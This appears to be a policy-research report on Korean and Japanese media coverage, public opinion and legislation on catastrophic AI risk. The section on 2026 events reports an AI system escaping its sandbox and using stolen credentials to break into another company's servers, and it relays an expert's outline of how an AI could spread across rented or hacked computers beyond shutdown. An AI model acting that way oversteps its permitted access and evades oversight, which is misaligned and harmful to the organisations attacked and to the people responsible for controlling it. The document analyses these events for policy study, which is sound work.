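| Superintelligence | 초지능, 초인공지능 | 超知能, 超人工知能, ASI | Companies use the same words to attract investment |

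Official and journalistic Korean use different terms for losing control of AI. *AI 위험 유형 및 사례 분석*, from the state-funded Software Policy & Research Institute (소프트웨어정책연구소), lists 제어 불가 (roughly "uncontrollability") among the possible risks of frontier models. *미국은 "AI가 인류 멸망시킨다" 떨 때, 중국은 택시기사도 AI 드라마 본다?*, an article by Jin (진, 2026) on a South Korean AI news site, uses 통제 상실 ("loss of control"). A search for either phrase would miss the other text. Korean newspapers also use "AI" for avian influenza, so a search for "AI" and "mass deaths" would return many reports on poultry farms.

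Some relevant articles contain none of the terms in the table. In September 2026 Kim (김) reported that most Americans were worried about AI one day surpassing human intelligence. The article describes the idea behind superintelligence without using any of those terms.

Keyword searches can collect many irrelevant articles. In an English-language study, *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles, some of them about the airline Air India. They then used a language model to keep only articles with AI among their three central topics, which left 8,924, fewer than one in five.

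Adding a word such as "threat" does not solve the problem. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) describes a news story that contained both "threat" and "artificial intelligence", but the threats were government actions against universities, and AI came up only in a phrase from MIT about its beneficial use. The researchers therefore read samples of articles and counted an article as relevant only if it connected an AI system to an actual or possible harm. Counting articles about catastrophic risk would need a stricter rule that requires a connection to mass death, extinction or a permanent loss of control.

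### Sorting articles by topic and by frame

Topic models don't require researchers to choose search words. The software groups texts that use similar vocabulary, and the researcher then labels each group. This works well for big subjects and badly for small ones. Kim and Jung used a topic model on South Korean news and readers' comments, merging similar groups and allowing no more than 60. One comment they quote predicts that ChatGPT will be a man-made disaster and compares it to *The Terminator*, with machines overpowering humans and keeping them as servants. The model put it in a group that Kim and Jung labelled "cryptocurrencies and damages".

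Human coders read each article and assign it to a category, so they can recognise a warning whatever words the journalist chose. The work is slow, which limits most studies to a few hundred articles, and the results can't be more detailed than the categories. If coders have only a "crisis" category, articles on extinction and on leaked customer data are counted together.

Language models can now classify tens of thousands of articles in place of human coders. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) tested one on 1,060 statements that two of them had already classified. The model found 95% of the 38 statements about existential risk, their term for threats to humanity's survival, including misalignment and loss of control. But a quarter of the statements it put in that category belonged elsewhere. The instructions printed in the paper describe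 "existential threats" in terms of unequal access to AI, apparently because someone copied the text from the entry on ethics. The model seems to have relied on the category's name instead, which worked in English. Whether this would work as well on Korean or Japanese articles is unknown.

### What the studies found

In the broadest study of South Korea, Kim and Jung collected 56,468 articles containing "generative AI" that 115 outlets published on Naver between January 2023 and June 2024, and split them into about 1.8 million sentences. The six largest topics were companies' use of AI, AI and robots, new business models such as Microsoft's Copilot, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, changes in the stock market, and stock investment. None of these is about catastrophe, and neither are the other topics they name, such as chatbots, smartphones and information security. However, the top six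 make up only 11.6% of the sentences, so the rest could include a modest amount of writing on extinction.

They also compared the vocabulary of the news with a list of 22 AI risks that other researchers had drawn from government guidelines. Cybersecurity came closest, with a score of 0.576 on a scale where 1 means identical, followed by misuse (0.558) and industry disruption (0.518). The list has no entry for extinction, and its "misuse" entry covers plagiarism and cheating, not biological weapons. The nearest entry to loss of control is "governance" (0.510), which covers problems with human control over AI behaviour but also incompatible systems and fragmented data. The scores measure how similar two sets of words are, not how much coverage each risk received.

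*Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Mikyung Chang of Korea University had two coders sort 584 newspaper articles by hand into a "development" frame and a "crisis" frame. The articles came from the conservative *Chosun Ilbo* and the progressive *Hankyoreh* and were published between the day of ChatGPT's release and the end of June 2023. *Chosun Ilbo* mostly used the development frame, writing about growth, productivity and better healthcare. *Hankyoreh* was more likely to use the crisis frame, often writing about privacy, job losses, misinformation and growing dependence on AI.

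Progressive newspapers in South Korea may not be the ones that cover extinction. In Allaham and colleagues' collection, right-leaning outlets reported existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets reported environmental damage more often than right-leaning ones. A newspaper concerned about workers and privacy may have little interest in human extinction, and Chang's two frames can't separate the two concerns.

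The same collection comes closest to a figure for catastrophic risk that includes any Japanese news. Of 16,312 English-language articles reporting harms from AI between January 2022 and October 2024, 7.2% mentioned an existential risk. Economic risks, which include job losses, appeared in 25.3%, and deception and manipulation in 18.5%. The articles mentioning an existential risk made up about 2.8% of all 42,853 AI articles in the collection. If the model made the same errors throughout as it did in the test, the 7.2% and 2.8% figures are slightly too high.

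Japan contributed 1,560 of the 42,853 articles that Allaham and colleagues analyzed, and South Korea contributed none. The study gives results only by region, and Japan supplied 15% of the Asian articles while India supplied 48%, so the Asian figures reflect Indian coverage far more than Japanese. English-language outlets in Japan write largely for foreign residents and readers abroad, so their choice of stories may have little in common with that of the *Yomiuri* or the *Asahi*.

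| Study | News covered | Period | AI articles | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolan, on Chang's study | Two South Korean newspapers | November 2022 to June 2023 | 584 | No separate category |
| Kim and Jung | 115 South Korean outlets on Naver | January 2023 to June 2024 | 56,468 | Not on the list of 22 risks |
| Allaham and colleagues | English-language news from 27 countries, including Japan | January 2022 to October 2024 | 42,853 | 7.2% of articles on harms |
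| Piper and Pearman | English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East | January 2022 to September 2024 | 8,924 | No separate category |

Language explains much of the gap. A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, partly because the researchers could check articles only in English. *언론은 인공지능(AI)을 어떻게 다루는가?* (Park, Kim and Kim [박종화, 김민성, 김정환], 2022) compares the South Korean and American press using keywords, topic models and language networks, but it appeared eight months before ChatGPT.

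South Korea now has a better baseline for press coverage. *2024-2025년 국내 과학 언론 보도 현황 통계 조사* (Park Dae-min 박대민, 2026) measured the volume of science and technology coverage and identified the main issues month by month. The study was meant to support long-term tracking, so a repeat for 2026 could show whether the summer's AI incidents ranked among the year's big science stories.

### The open letters of 2023 and the Seoul summit

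In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. Chang's sample of articles covers both dates and an additional month. If the two warnings had dominated *Hankyoreh*'s coverage, Dolan's list of common themes would probably have included survival or loss of control. Their absence is only weak evidence that the warnings were a minor part of the coverage, because a short list can leave out fairly frequent themes.

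In Japan, newspapers had their own complaints about AI companies that spring. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (日本新聞協会) set out its concerns in *生成AIによる報道コンテンツ利用をめぐる見解* on 17 May 2023, eight weeks after the pause letter and two days before the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima. It warned that people could use AI to spread false information and political propaganda on a large scale, and to mass-produce articles by rewording those of real news organisations. It also objected to AI companies using copyrighted work without permission and training models on sensitive personal data.

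The publishers had money at stake because AI companies were using their articles, so the industry had a reason to keep copyright and false information in the news whether or not readers had asked about them. But a trade association doesn't decide what reporters write, and people campaigning against the risk of extinction from AI could make some of the same complaints, namely that laws had not kept up with AI and that developers disclosed too little.

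Unlike the letters, the Seoul summit of May 2024 took place in South Korea and involved its president and companies, so editors there could cover it as domestic news. A local setting had also made a large difference to coverage in March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul and newspapers wrote of an "AlphaGo shock".

Kim and Jung's data include the summit but can hardly show its effect. Their collection ends less than six weeks afterwards, and those weeks make up about 7% of an 18-month period, so even heavy coverage of the summit would not have stood out among the business stories. Their search term would also have missed any summit report that mentioned "AI safety" but not generative AI. Kim and Jung did find sudden bursts of coverage on top of a steady rise, which they interpret as the media setting an agenda, but they don't match the bursts to particular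 warnings or meetings.

A simple search of BIGKinds could show whether the share of AI articles mentioning extinction or loss of control rose only during the Seoul summit. No published study appears to have made that comparison, or the equivalent one for the Hiroshima summit using Japanese databases.

### The warnings and break-ins of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 newspapers had actual incidents to report. In July an OpenAI system escaped its closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in an essay for the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

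Japan Today's *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, by the San Francisco reporter Barbara Ortutay, gave readers in Japan a detailed account in English of how people could seriously lose control of AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, described step by step how a system might rent or hack other computers until nobody could switch it off. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, replied that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the companies' security was extremely lax. A researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne also blamed negligence. The article presented both sides fairly, but the people and companies in the dispute were American.

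News On Japan's *Rapid AI Advances Raise Questions Over Safety*, from 14 October, is a partial exception because its commentators were Japanese. Onishi Yoichi, of the broadcaster TBS, explained why a system might break rules in pursuit of a goal by imagining an AI that was told to finish first in a marathon and took a taxi. The education entrepreneur Kishitani Ranmaru said that AI able to improve itself could develop in directions nobody can predict. So the Japanese media did not simply translate American warnings. But the danger under discussion came from an American laboratory, in the OpenAI break-in, while the benefits in the report were in Japan, where companies including Capcom, Sony and Square Enix were using AI to make video games.

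Two South Korean outlets reported a CNN poll on American fears of AI on 24 September. The *Segye Ilbo* newspaper published Lim (임), 2026, *AI가 무섭다”…美 10명 중 9명, 기술 발전에 ‘기대보다 우려’*, in its international section at 9.53 p.m. The news site iNews24 published Kim's article two minutes later under a nearly identical headline, so both reporters may have worked from the same agency copy.

Kim's sources were CNN and its polling company. To show that the concern crossed party lines, Kim used CNN's example of Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, American political opponents who both want AI regulated. Kim also reported that 71% of Americans thought their federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. The article doesn't mention South Korea's own AI Basic Act, an obvious comparison that had been in force for eight months, or quote any South Korean experts or politicians.

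A poll of Americans is foreign news, so a short report on one doesn't need a local angle. Jin's article of 1 December is more revealing because Jin chose the comparison. It contrasts Silicon Valley and Washington, where people argue about the probability that AI will destroy humanity, with Beijing, where a taxi driver watches AI-made dramas at a red light. Jin draws on Gallup's 37-country survey and an essay in the British newspaper *The Guardian* by a writer living in Beijing, and concludes that China is already running towards "the next survival game" while the West asks philosophical questions.

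The article gives no figure for South Korea, so its readers must decide for themselves which side they belong on. Jin seems to sympathize with the Chinese example, in which fear of extinction looks like a luxury of rich Western countries and a reason they may fall behind. A South Korean who already worries about foreign competition would find that persuasive. But Jin also reports that many Chinese fear losing their jobs and that Beijing bans "AI boyfriend" apps to protect minors, so the picture of China is not entirely positive.

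At least one story from the same month as the CNN poll originated in South Korea. In its survey of managers, the *Electronic Times* treated loss of control as a question for South Koreans.

### Why the warnings read as foreign news

Part of the explanation may be whom reporters call. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, an article for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, Nielsen notes that industry sources tend to lead reporting on AI and that journalists often take their claims at face value. In the United States, these sources include Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies and warns about catastrophe. A reporter in Seoul who calls Naver, Kakao or Samsung is more likely to hear about a product or an investment. Relying on industry sources would therefore produce warnings in American news and, in South Korean news, business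 stories like those in Kim and Jung's six largest topics.

Nielsen's point is about AI news in general, so applying it to South Korea is an inference. The Reuters Institute's surveys on generative AI and news include Japan, but they measure how people use AI and what they think of news made with it, not how newspapers cover AI's dangers.

Imported stories may also bring an American tone. Piper and Pearman found that an article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative in North American news, against 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. For North American articles on other subjects, the chance was 41%. After they adjusted for this general negativity, the extra caution in North American coverage of AI shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. They didn't study Japan or South Korea, but editors and readers there may discount American warnings about AI if they know that American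 news is negative about most things.

A warning about AI does not necessarily carry less weight because it comes from abroad. People in both countries use ChatGPT, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco can attack a server in Osaka as easily as one in New York. The data breaches of October 2026 showed that AI danger quickly becomes domestic news in Japan when the victims are Japanese companies. But those reports were about stolen customer records, and a reader could follow all of them without coming across the idea that people might lose control of AI.

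These examples are not a representative sample. Two of the five articles from 2026 come from English-language sites in Japan, two are short reports on the same poll, and one is a feature on a specialist site. They show that South Korean and Japanese readers had access to the warnings and that some outlets presented them as other people's concern, but not how typical this was of the *Asahi*, the *Yomiuri* or South Korean television news. A search of those outlets' archives might turn up editorials demanding action from Tokyo or Seoul.

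### Whether coverage moved opinion

No published poll in either country seems to have asked the same question about catastrophic AI risk before and after any of the three moments. South Korea's science ministry ran its AI survey soon after the Seoul summit but had no earlier round for comparison. The *Electronic Times* surveyed managers after the warnings of 2026 but has no matching survey from before them.

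Kim and Jung's study also provides an indirect test through its analysis of reader comments. For each article, they collected the ten comments with the most likes minus dislikes, then removed very short ones, leaving 46,662. The articles were mainly about companies and products, but the largest groups of comments dealt with short selling, the iPhone and Samsung's Galaxy phones, internet companies, the regulation of games, and losses on cryptocurrencies. Commenters evidently used AI news to discuss things that already bothered them.

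Of the 22 risks, misuse, industry disruption and governance ranked in the top five in both the news and the comments. The top five in the news also included cybersecurity and AI's invented answers, and the top five in the comments included jobs and data leaks. Kim and Jung conclude that the media had limited influence on readers' sense of risk, and they expect public debate to settle on industrial change instead of AI ethics or global rules. But the scores often differ by only a hundredth of a point, and people who write popular comments on Naver are hardly typical of the public. If their conclusion holds, a burst of articles about extinction would not be enough to make South Koreans talk about it.

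The political split that Chang found suggests another test. If newspapers shape opinion, readers of *Hankyoreh* should worry more about AI than readers of *Chosun Ilbo* with similar political views. The comparison needs readers with similar views because people choose a newspaper that agrees with them.

The best way to measure the effect in Japan is the communications ministry's yearly survey. The latest round, in early 2026, came before the break-ins and warnings, so they can't have caused the rise in worry that it recorded. If the ministry keeps to its schedule, the next round will take place in early 2027, a few months after the warnings, and will allow a before-and-after comparison of worry about fakes, crime and bad judgements by AI. The same comparison won't be possible for fear of losing control of AI, because the earlier rounds didn't include that risk.

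## Who pressed governments and parliaments, and what the AI laws took up

South Korea's parliament adopted the country's first general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and Japan's Diet adopted its first, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. Japanese officials cited public anxiety as a reason for their law. In South Korea, the main disputes in parliament's final committee were about defence, copyright and the government's power to investigate companies. Businesses lobbied in detail over both laws. A Japanese government panel listed loss of control as the only AI risk that no existing law covered, but few people outside government and industry seem to have pressed for action on it.

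### Support for regulation, and what voters put first

Most Japanese people supported regulating AI well before the government proposed a law. In a telephone poll of 1,046 people by the news agency Kyodo at the end of April 2023, 69.4% wanted stricter regulation of AI development, according to The Japan Times. More respondents were probably thinking of chatbots than of powerful future systems, since the newspaper linked the result to concern about ChatGPT and the unauthorised collection of personal data. Some may have had future systems in mind, because the question was about developing AI and the poll came about five weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. Japan had no AI law at the time, so "stricter" could have meant almost any rule.

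A majority in a poll like this doesn't force a government to act. In the same survey, 63.7% worried about a resurgence of Covid-19, but the Japanese government still downgraded the disease's legal status nine days later, as planned. In South Korea, by contrast, most respondents to the science ministry's 2024 survey put innovation ahead of regulation.

AI hardly features among the issues voters say matter most. The survey that Ishii analysed ran from 19 January to 26 February 2026, overlapping with a snap election in Japan. Its respondents were most anxious about a collapse of the pension system, large disasters, higher taxes and worse medical services. Cyberattacks ranked lower, along with terrorism and armed conflict. Ishii does not mention AI, possibly because the questionnaire left it out. Worry about cyberattacks is a partial substitute for worry about AI, but the survey took place eight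 months before the surge in data breaches.

Gallup Korea (2026) asks people to explain their opinion of the president in their own words, which is closer to a test of salience. It interviewed 1,000 adults from 8 to 10 September 2026, and 511 disapproved of President Lee Jae-myung's performance. Of these, 24% gave property policy as the reason, 16% appointments and 10% the economy. AI is not among the reasons listed, even though the list includes some given by only 3% of the group. Lee had made AI a flagship policy, so people who thought the government was rushing into it could have said so. But someone who feared losing control of AI might not have blamed Lee.

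Neither country appears to have had a petition or demonstration about extinction or loss of control on the scale of the rallies that preceded the 2024 deepfake law.

### How Japanese officials used public anxiety

Japan's AI law grew out of the work of an expert panel, the AI Institutional Study Group, which the government set up under its AI Strategy Council in July 2024. Matsuo Yutaka, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired both bodies. Their interim report of February 2025, *中間とりまとめ* (AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group, 2025), cited a survey of 17,193 people in 17 countries by the consulting firm KPMG. In Japan, 13% of respondents thought existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

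The Cabinet Office used the same figures to justify the bill. Its one-page summary, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案* (2025), gives two reasons for legislating: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were anxious about AI. At the very least, officials thought public anxiety would help their case.

The summary made Japanese demand for regulation look unusually strong by comparing Japan's 77% with 67% for the United States, 65% for Germany and 56% for China. Among all 17 countries, according to the panel, Japan was in the middle.

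The panel treated anxiety largely as an obstacle to using AI. It noted that many people were uneasy and that Japan lagged in AI development and use, and it concluded that Japan had to make AI more transparent to promote it. One survey it reproduced supports this view. Of 620 people with little or no wish to use generative AI, 22% said they would want to if there were proper ways to monitor and audit its use. Another survey, of 4,000 people, suggests that the public had crime in mind. The most common answer, chosen by 66%, was that the government should strengthen legal measures against the misuse of AI.

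The interim report included catastrophic AI risk in a table of 14 risks and the main laws that applied to each. The last risk was that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that this could throw society into confusion. It was the only one for which the panel listed no applicable law. The panel left the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to the ministries responsible for national security.

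The panel did not propose a law to fill the gap. It wanted binding rules only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, and warned that Japanese firms were so careful to obey the law that new rules might make them hesitate to develop AI. The choice of witnesses may have encouraged the panel's caution. Nine of the 15 witnesses were companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and NTT, and the rest were mostly academics, lawyers and technical bodies. One of the study group's 14 members came from a consumer organisation.

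### 4,557 comments and a law without penalties

The best record of direct public pressure on either law is the Japanese government's consultation on a draft of the interim report, which ran from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. According to the panel secretariat's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), 1,868 individuals sent 4,217 comments and 38 organisations sent another 340.

Individuals wrote mainly about copyright, deepfakes, false information and the need for regulation. Many wanted penalties, and some wanted companies to disclose the data they used to train AI. One suggested that Japan aim to be the country with the least anxiety about generative AI, instead of the easiest place to develop it. Organisations wrote mainly about government investigations and certification schemes, and many asked for light requirements that matched international rules.

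People who answer a consultation are not a representative sample of the public, and artists who believed that AI companies had copied their work had a strong reason to write. People alarmed about extinction could also have written, but the secretariat did not list extinction among the main subjects that individuals raised. None of the 38 organisations was devoted to catastrophic AI risk.

In response to the comments, the panel added that government guidelines should consider both steps by developers to reduce inappropriate output and appropriate transparency about training data. It did not add penalties, answering that criminal law already covered the misuse of AI. It did add recent cases, such as one in which someone had used generative AI to write a computer virus.

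The clearest request for action on loss of control came from JEITA, an association of electronics companies. In the draft, the panel had found no applicable law for two risks, losing control of AGI and harmful relationships between people and AI, such as when someone absorbed in conversations with a chatbot dies by suicide. JEITA proposed that any new law concentrate on risks like these, and the panel noted the proposal for future reference. An individual pointed out that Japan had a law on suicide prevention, and the panel added it to the table, which left loss of control as the only risk without an applicable law. JEITA also argued against rules that only large companies could afford to follow, so it may have been more interested in keeping any new law narrow than worried about AGI.

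Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru had already told officials to submit a bill soon, according to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). In April 2025 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, its partner Komeito, and two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and Nippon Ishin, voted for the bill in a lower house committee. The Communists and Reiwa voted against it. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025) reports that the Communist member Shiokawa Tetsuya objected to the bill's description of AI as important for security, and to Japan's joint research with the United States on AI for drones that fly alongside fighter jets. The minister in charge replied that the government did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons.

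Shiokawa's objection was about human control over weapons that governments choose to build. The ban on military AI that Shiokawa wanted would not affect a civilian model that copied itself to another computer.

The upper house passed the bill on 28 May. The law sets up a headquarters of the whole cabinet, led by the prime minister, and requires a basic plan for AI. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate cases where AI harms people's rights and offer guidance. But the law has no penalties, and the law firm White & Case (2026), in *日本初の「AI 法」が成立*, describes it as not a major departure from Japan's earlier reliance on guidelines. The 77% who wanted regulation got a law, but it is weaker than many individual commenters had asked for.

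The Diet came closest to addressing catastrophic AI risk in non-binding resolutions attached to the bill. The lower house committee, in its *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), and the upper house committee, in its own resolution, both asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, which means making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. They also asked for action on deepfake pornography and support for Japanese AI models. The upper house committee's resolution also covered AI's effects on jobs and data centres' electricity use.

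The upper house committee also asked the government to consider regulation in proportion to risk if new dangers materialised that existing laws could not handle. That condition suits fraud or deepfakes, where lawmakers can learn from the first cases, but after extinction or a permanent loss of control it would be too late to regulate.

### South Korea: nineteen bills and a duty for the largest models

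The AI Basic Act combined 19 bills, five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2024), in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과*. Parliament passed it with the support of both main parties on 26 December 2024, just over three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol briefly declared martial law.

In the judiciary committee on 17 December, members agreed that the law should pass quickly but argued over its details. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes three disputes. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party questioned the exemption for defence and national security, and asked whether the state could use it to track politicians, as had happened during the martial law crisis. The science minister answered that separate laws on defence could follow. Park Jun-tae of the ruling People Power Party objected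 to the science ministry's power to investigate companies. A culture ministry official wanted AI developers to disclose lists of their training data, but Kim Hyun, another Democratic member, rejected the idea.

Four civil society organisations sent South Korea's parliament a joint statement demanding stronger safety measures in the AI law (MLex, *South Korea civil society groups demand AI law contain more safety*). They said the proposals lacked clauses to reduce risks and assign responsibility (MLex, *South Korea AI law proposals lack safety measures, civil society groups warn*). This is evidence of pressure from outside parliament, but from only a few organisations, and "safety" could cover anything from biased hiring software to loss of control.

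When the Act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) highlighted its support for industry, its rules for "high-impact" and generative AI, and its new bodies, including an AI safety institute. High-impact AI means systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Yang (양승엽), writing for a state research institute, concluded that the Act mixed the European emphasis on rights with the American emphasis on industry and leaned towards the American approach (Yang, 2025, *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*).

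Article 32, the part of the Act closest to the Seoul commitments, was not among the ministry's three highlights. It applies to AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree. Companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of these systems throughout their life, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) lists this "high-performance" AI among the categories the Act regulates, alongside high-impact and generative AI.

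American business groups lobbied hardest over how the government would apply the Act. CCIA (2025), which represents large technology companies, asked for clearer definitions and objected to parts of the draft decree on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments. Kim and Omaar (2025), of the think tank ITIF, argued in *통합적 접근의 명암* that computing thresholds and labels would burden companies with paperwork without making them more accountable. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a software trade association, sent the ministry its views in October 2025 and commented on the draft decree in December.

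On 24 August 2026 the BSA asked the ministry to delay its draft notice on how companies should carry out their safety duties under Article 32 until work on revising the Act was finished. Article 32, which contains the most relevant duty for frontier AI, had by then been law for seven months, but the ministry was still consulting on the instructions for following it. There is no sign that voters noticed, and few knew the Act in detail.

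The presidential campaign of 2025 gave voters little reason to think about these duties. Lee Jae-myung's main AI pledge was funding. Chang reports that, as president, Lee appointed the head of LG's AI research institute as science minister and the head of Naver Cloud's AI centre as a senior presidential secretary. Naver had signed the Seoul commitments, so the second appointee may have known them, but the appointment also gave the industry a voice in government that civic groups did not have.

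*대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (National AI Strategy Committee and Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) sets out the government's priorities for 2026 to 2028. It aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its twelve strategic areas include computing infrastructure, talent, defence and "regulatory innovation", but none has "safety" in its title.

### Which worries each law answers

| Worry | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
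|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and false information | Requires companies to label AI-made content | Relies on guidelines, investigations and existing criminal law |
| Job losses | Offers no protection for workers whom AI replaces | Has no specific protection; the upper house committee asked for a study of the effects and for retraining |
| Falling behind other countries | Supports research, training data and data centres | Makes this its main purpose, through a cabinet-level headquarters and a basic plan |
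| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | Covers them only through the general safety duty for the largest models; exempts defence and national security uses | Adds no specific rule; security ministries and existing laws deal with them |
| Loss of control | Doesn't name it, but the safety duty for the largest models could cover it | Has no provision; both committees asked for alignment research |

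Both laws focus mainly on helping the AI industry, which is the issue companies lobby on most. South Korea's law goes further than Japan's on deepfakes, which fits the stronger public pressure there. For the largest models, however, South Korea created a legal duty even though its public was less worried about AI and less keen on regulation than Japan's, while Japan's panel identified the gap and left it open. The South Korean duty must therefore have come from something other than broad public demand, such as foreign laws or the Seoul summit.

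### How politicians reacted to the events of 2026

South Korean leaders reacted quickly in the summer of 2026, mostly to the danger of losing access to frontier models. In June a US government order led Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most advanced models. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for South Korea to build its own models and use its strength in chips as leverage. According to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026), fears about access sped up Seoul's plans for an AI model to defend critical infrastructure.

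On 20 July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government would develop a security-focused model for the public sector (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). At the end of August Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chair of the presidential AI council, warned that export controls on frontier models could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha wanted to review whether the national foundation model project could still narrow the gap with the leaders. A government that builds its own frontier model also takes on the risks that Article 32 is meant to control.

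Security experts came closer to the Seoul agenda. In July the Institute for National Security Strategy, a think tank affiliated with the intelligence service, recommended a national system for assessing the risks of frontier AI and a redesigned strategy for domestic models, according to ZDNet Korea's *美, 프론티어 AI에 안보 고삐* (2026).

Members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August (An (안), 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed letting the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. They argued that powerful new models had made such threats real and that the Act's general rules were not enough. Of the amendments An describes, this one comes closest to addressing catastrophic AI risk.

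Two Democratic bills dealt with security more narrowly. One would require companies to limit in advance what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The other would require public bodies to run security checks before using AI. The remaining bills reflected the many interests competing to shape the same law. Two would change the labelling rules, one by exempting simple edits such as colour correction. A third would make it easier to use data for training AI. A member of the small Progressive Party proposed stricter rules for AI that assigns and manages work, and another bill would protect children.

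On 7 August, two of the nine bills were open for public comment and the other seven were in committee. They showed that politicians were interested, but not yet that parliament would act. If the ministry followed the BSA's advice and waited for revisions, the bills could delay the existing safety duties, although one of them would tighten control of the riskiest models. In November, ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) reported that the European Union, several US states and Australia were replacing voluntary safety measures with legal duties. South Korean supporters of stricter rules can now point to these examples when companies complain that regulation will put them at a disadvantage.

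In Japan, Prime Minister Takaichi had set the direction before the incidents, asking in December 2025 for a fuller AI plan with investment targets, regulatory reform, training and a data strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). The part of the plan most relevant to frontier AI is strengthening the AI Safety Institute, which develops methods for testing AI. Officials also put this on the agenda, and a working group discussed it at three meetings in February and March 2026.

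In May the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) called for Japan to move from debating how strict regulation should be to designing trust, and to pursue "AI sovereignty". In July, after the American restrictions, the Cabinet Office was still promoting wider use of AI, especially in particular industries and robots. Its *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) cites an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save working time equal to that of about 12 million workers. When data breaches surged in October, Takaichi's meeting with ministers dealt with cybersecurity.

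The public had less time to influence the new plan than it had to influence the law. The government took comments on the panel's draft for four weeks, but it took comments on the draft plan for less than a week in June 2026. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business group, objected in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) and asked for about a month, arguing that nobody could gather the views of industry in so short a time. People without policy staff would have found it even harder to respond in time.

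## Whether weak public demand explains the weak political support

Japan's and South Korea's AI laws mostly dealt with the issues on which companies and citizens had pressed hardest, and catastrophic AI risk was hardly one of them. That fits the claim that weak public demand caused the weak political support. The claim rests on a short argument:

1. Voters in both countries gave catastrophic AI risk a low priority.
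2. Politicians put their time and money into what voters prioritise.
3. The promises made through the Hiroshima process and at Seoul therefore had no strong backers at home.

The conclusion that weak public demand explains the weak political support follows only if nobody except voters would have backed the promises. Security agencies, scientists or companies could have backed them for their own reasons, as could a prime minister who believed the warnings.

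### Whether voters gave the risk a low priority

No published poll in either country seems to have asked voters to rank catastrophic AI risk against other issues, so the evidence is indirect. The best evidence comes from open-ended responses. Extinction was not among the main subjects that individuals raised in the consultation on Japan's AI law, and the reasons South Koreans gave Gallup Korea for disapproving of their president did not include AI. The Japanese commenters cared enough about AI to write to the government, so the wider public probably gave extinction even less thought.

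Both records predate the loudest warnings. The consultation closed in January 2025, and Gallup Korea finished its interviews two days before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. The public may have come to see the risk as a higher priority since then. But both parliaments had passed their laws long before Amodei's call, so a later change in opinion can't have affected them.

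A harder objection is that politicians also think about what voters would demand after a disaster, which political scientists call latent opinion. A minister who expects blame if an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon has a reason to act now, even if no voter has mentioned it. The low priority voters give AI risk today weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it.

### Whether politicians follow voters' priorities

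Reviews of published research have found that public opinion substantially affects policy, and more so on issues the public cares more about. The effect stayed strong when researchers accounted for interest groups and elites. If the same is true in Japan and South Korea, politicians there had little reason to act on a risk that few voters mentioned.

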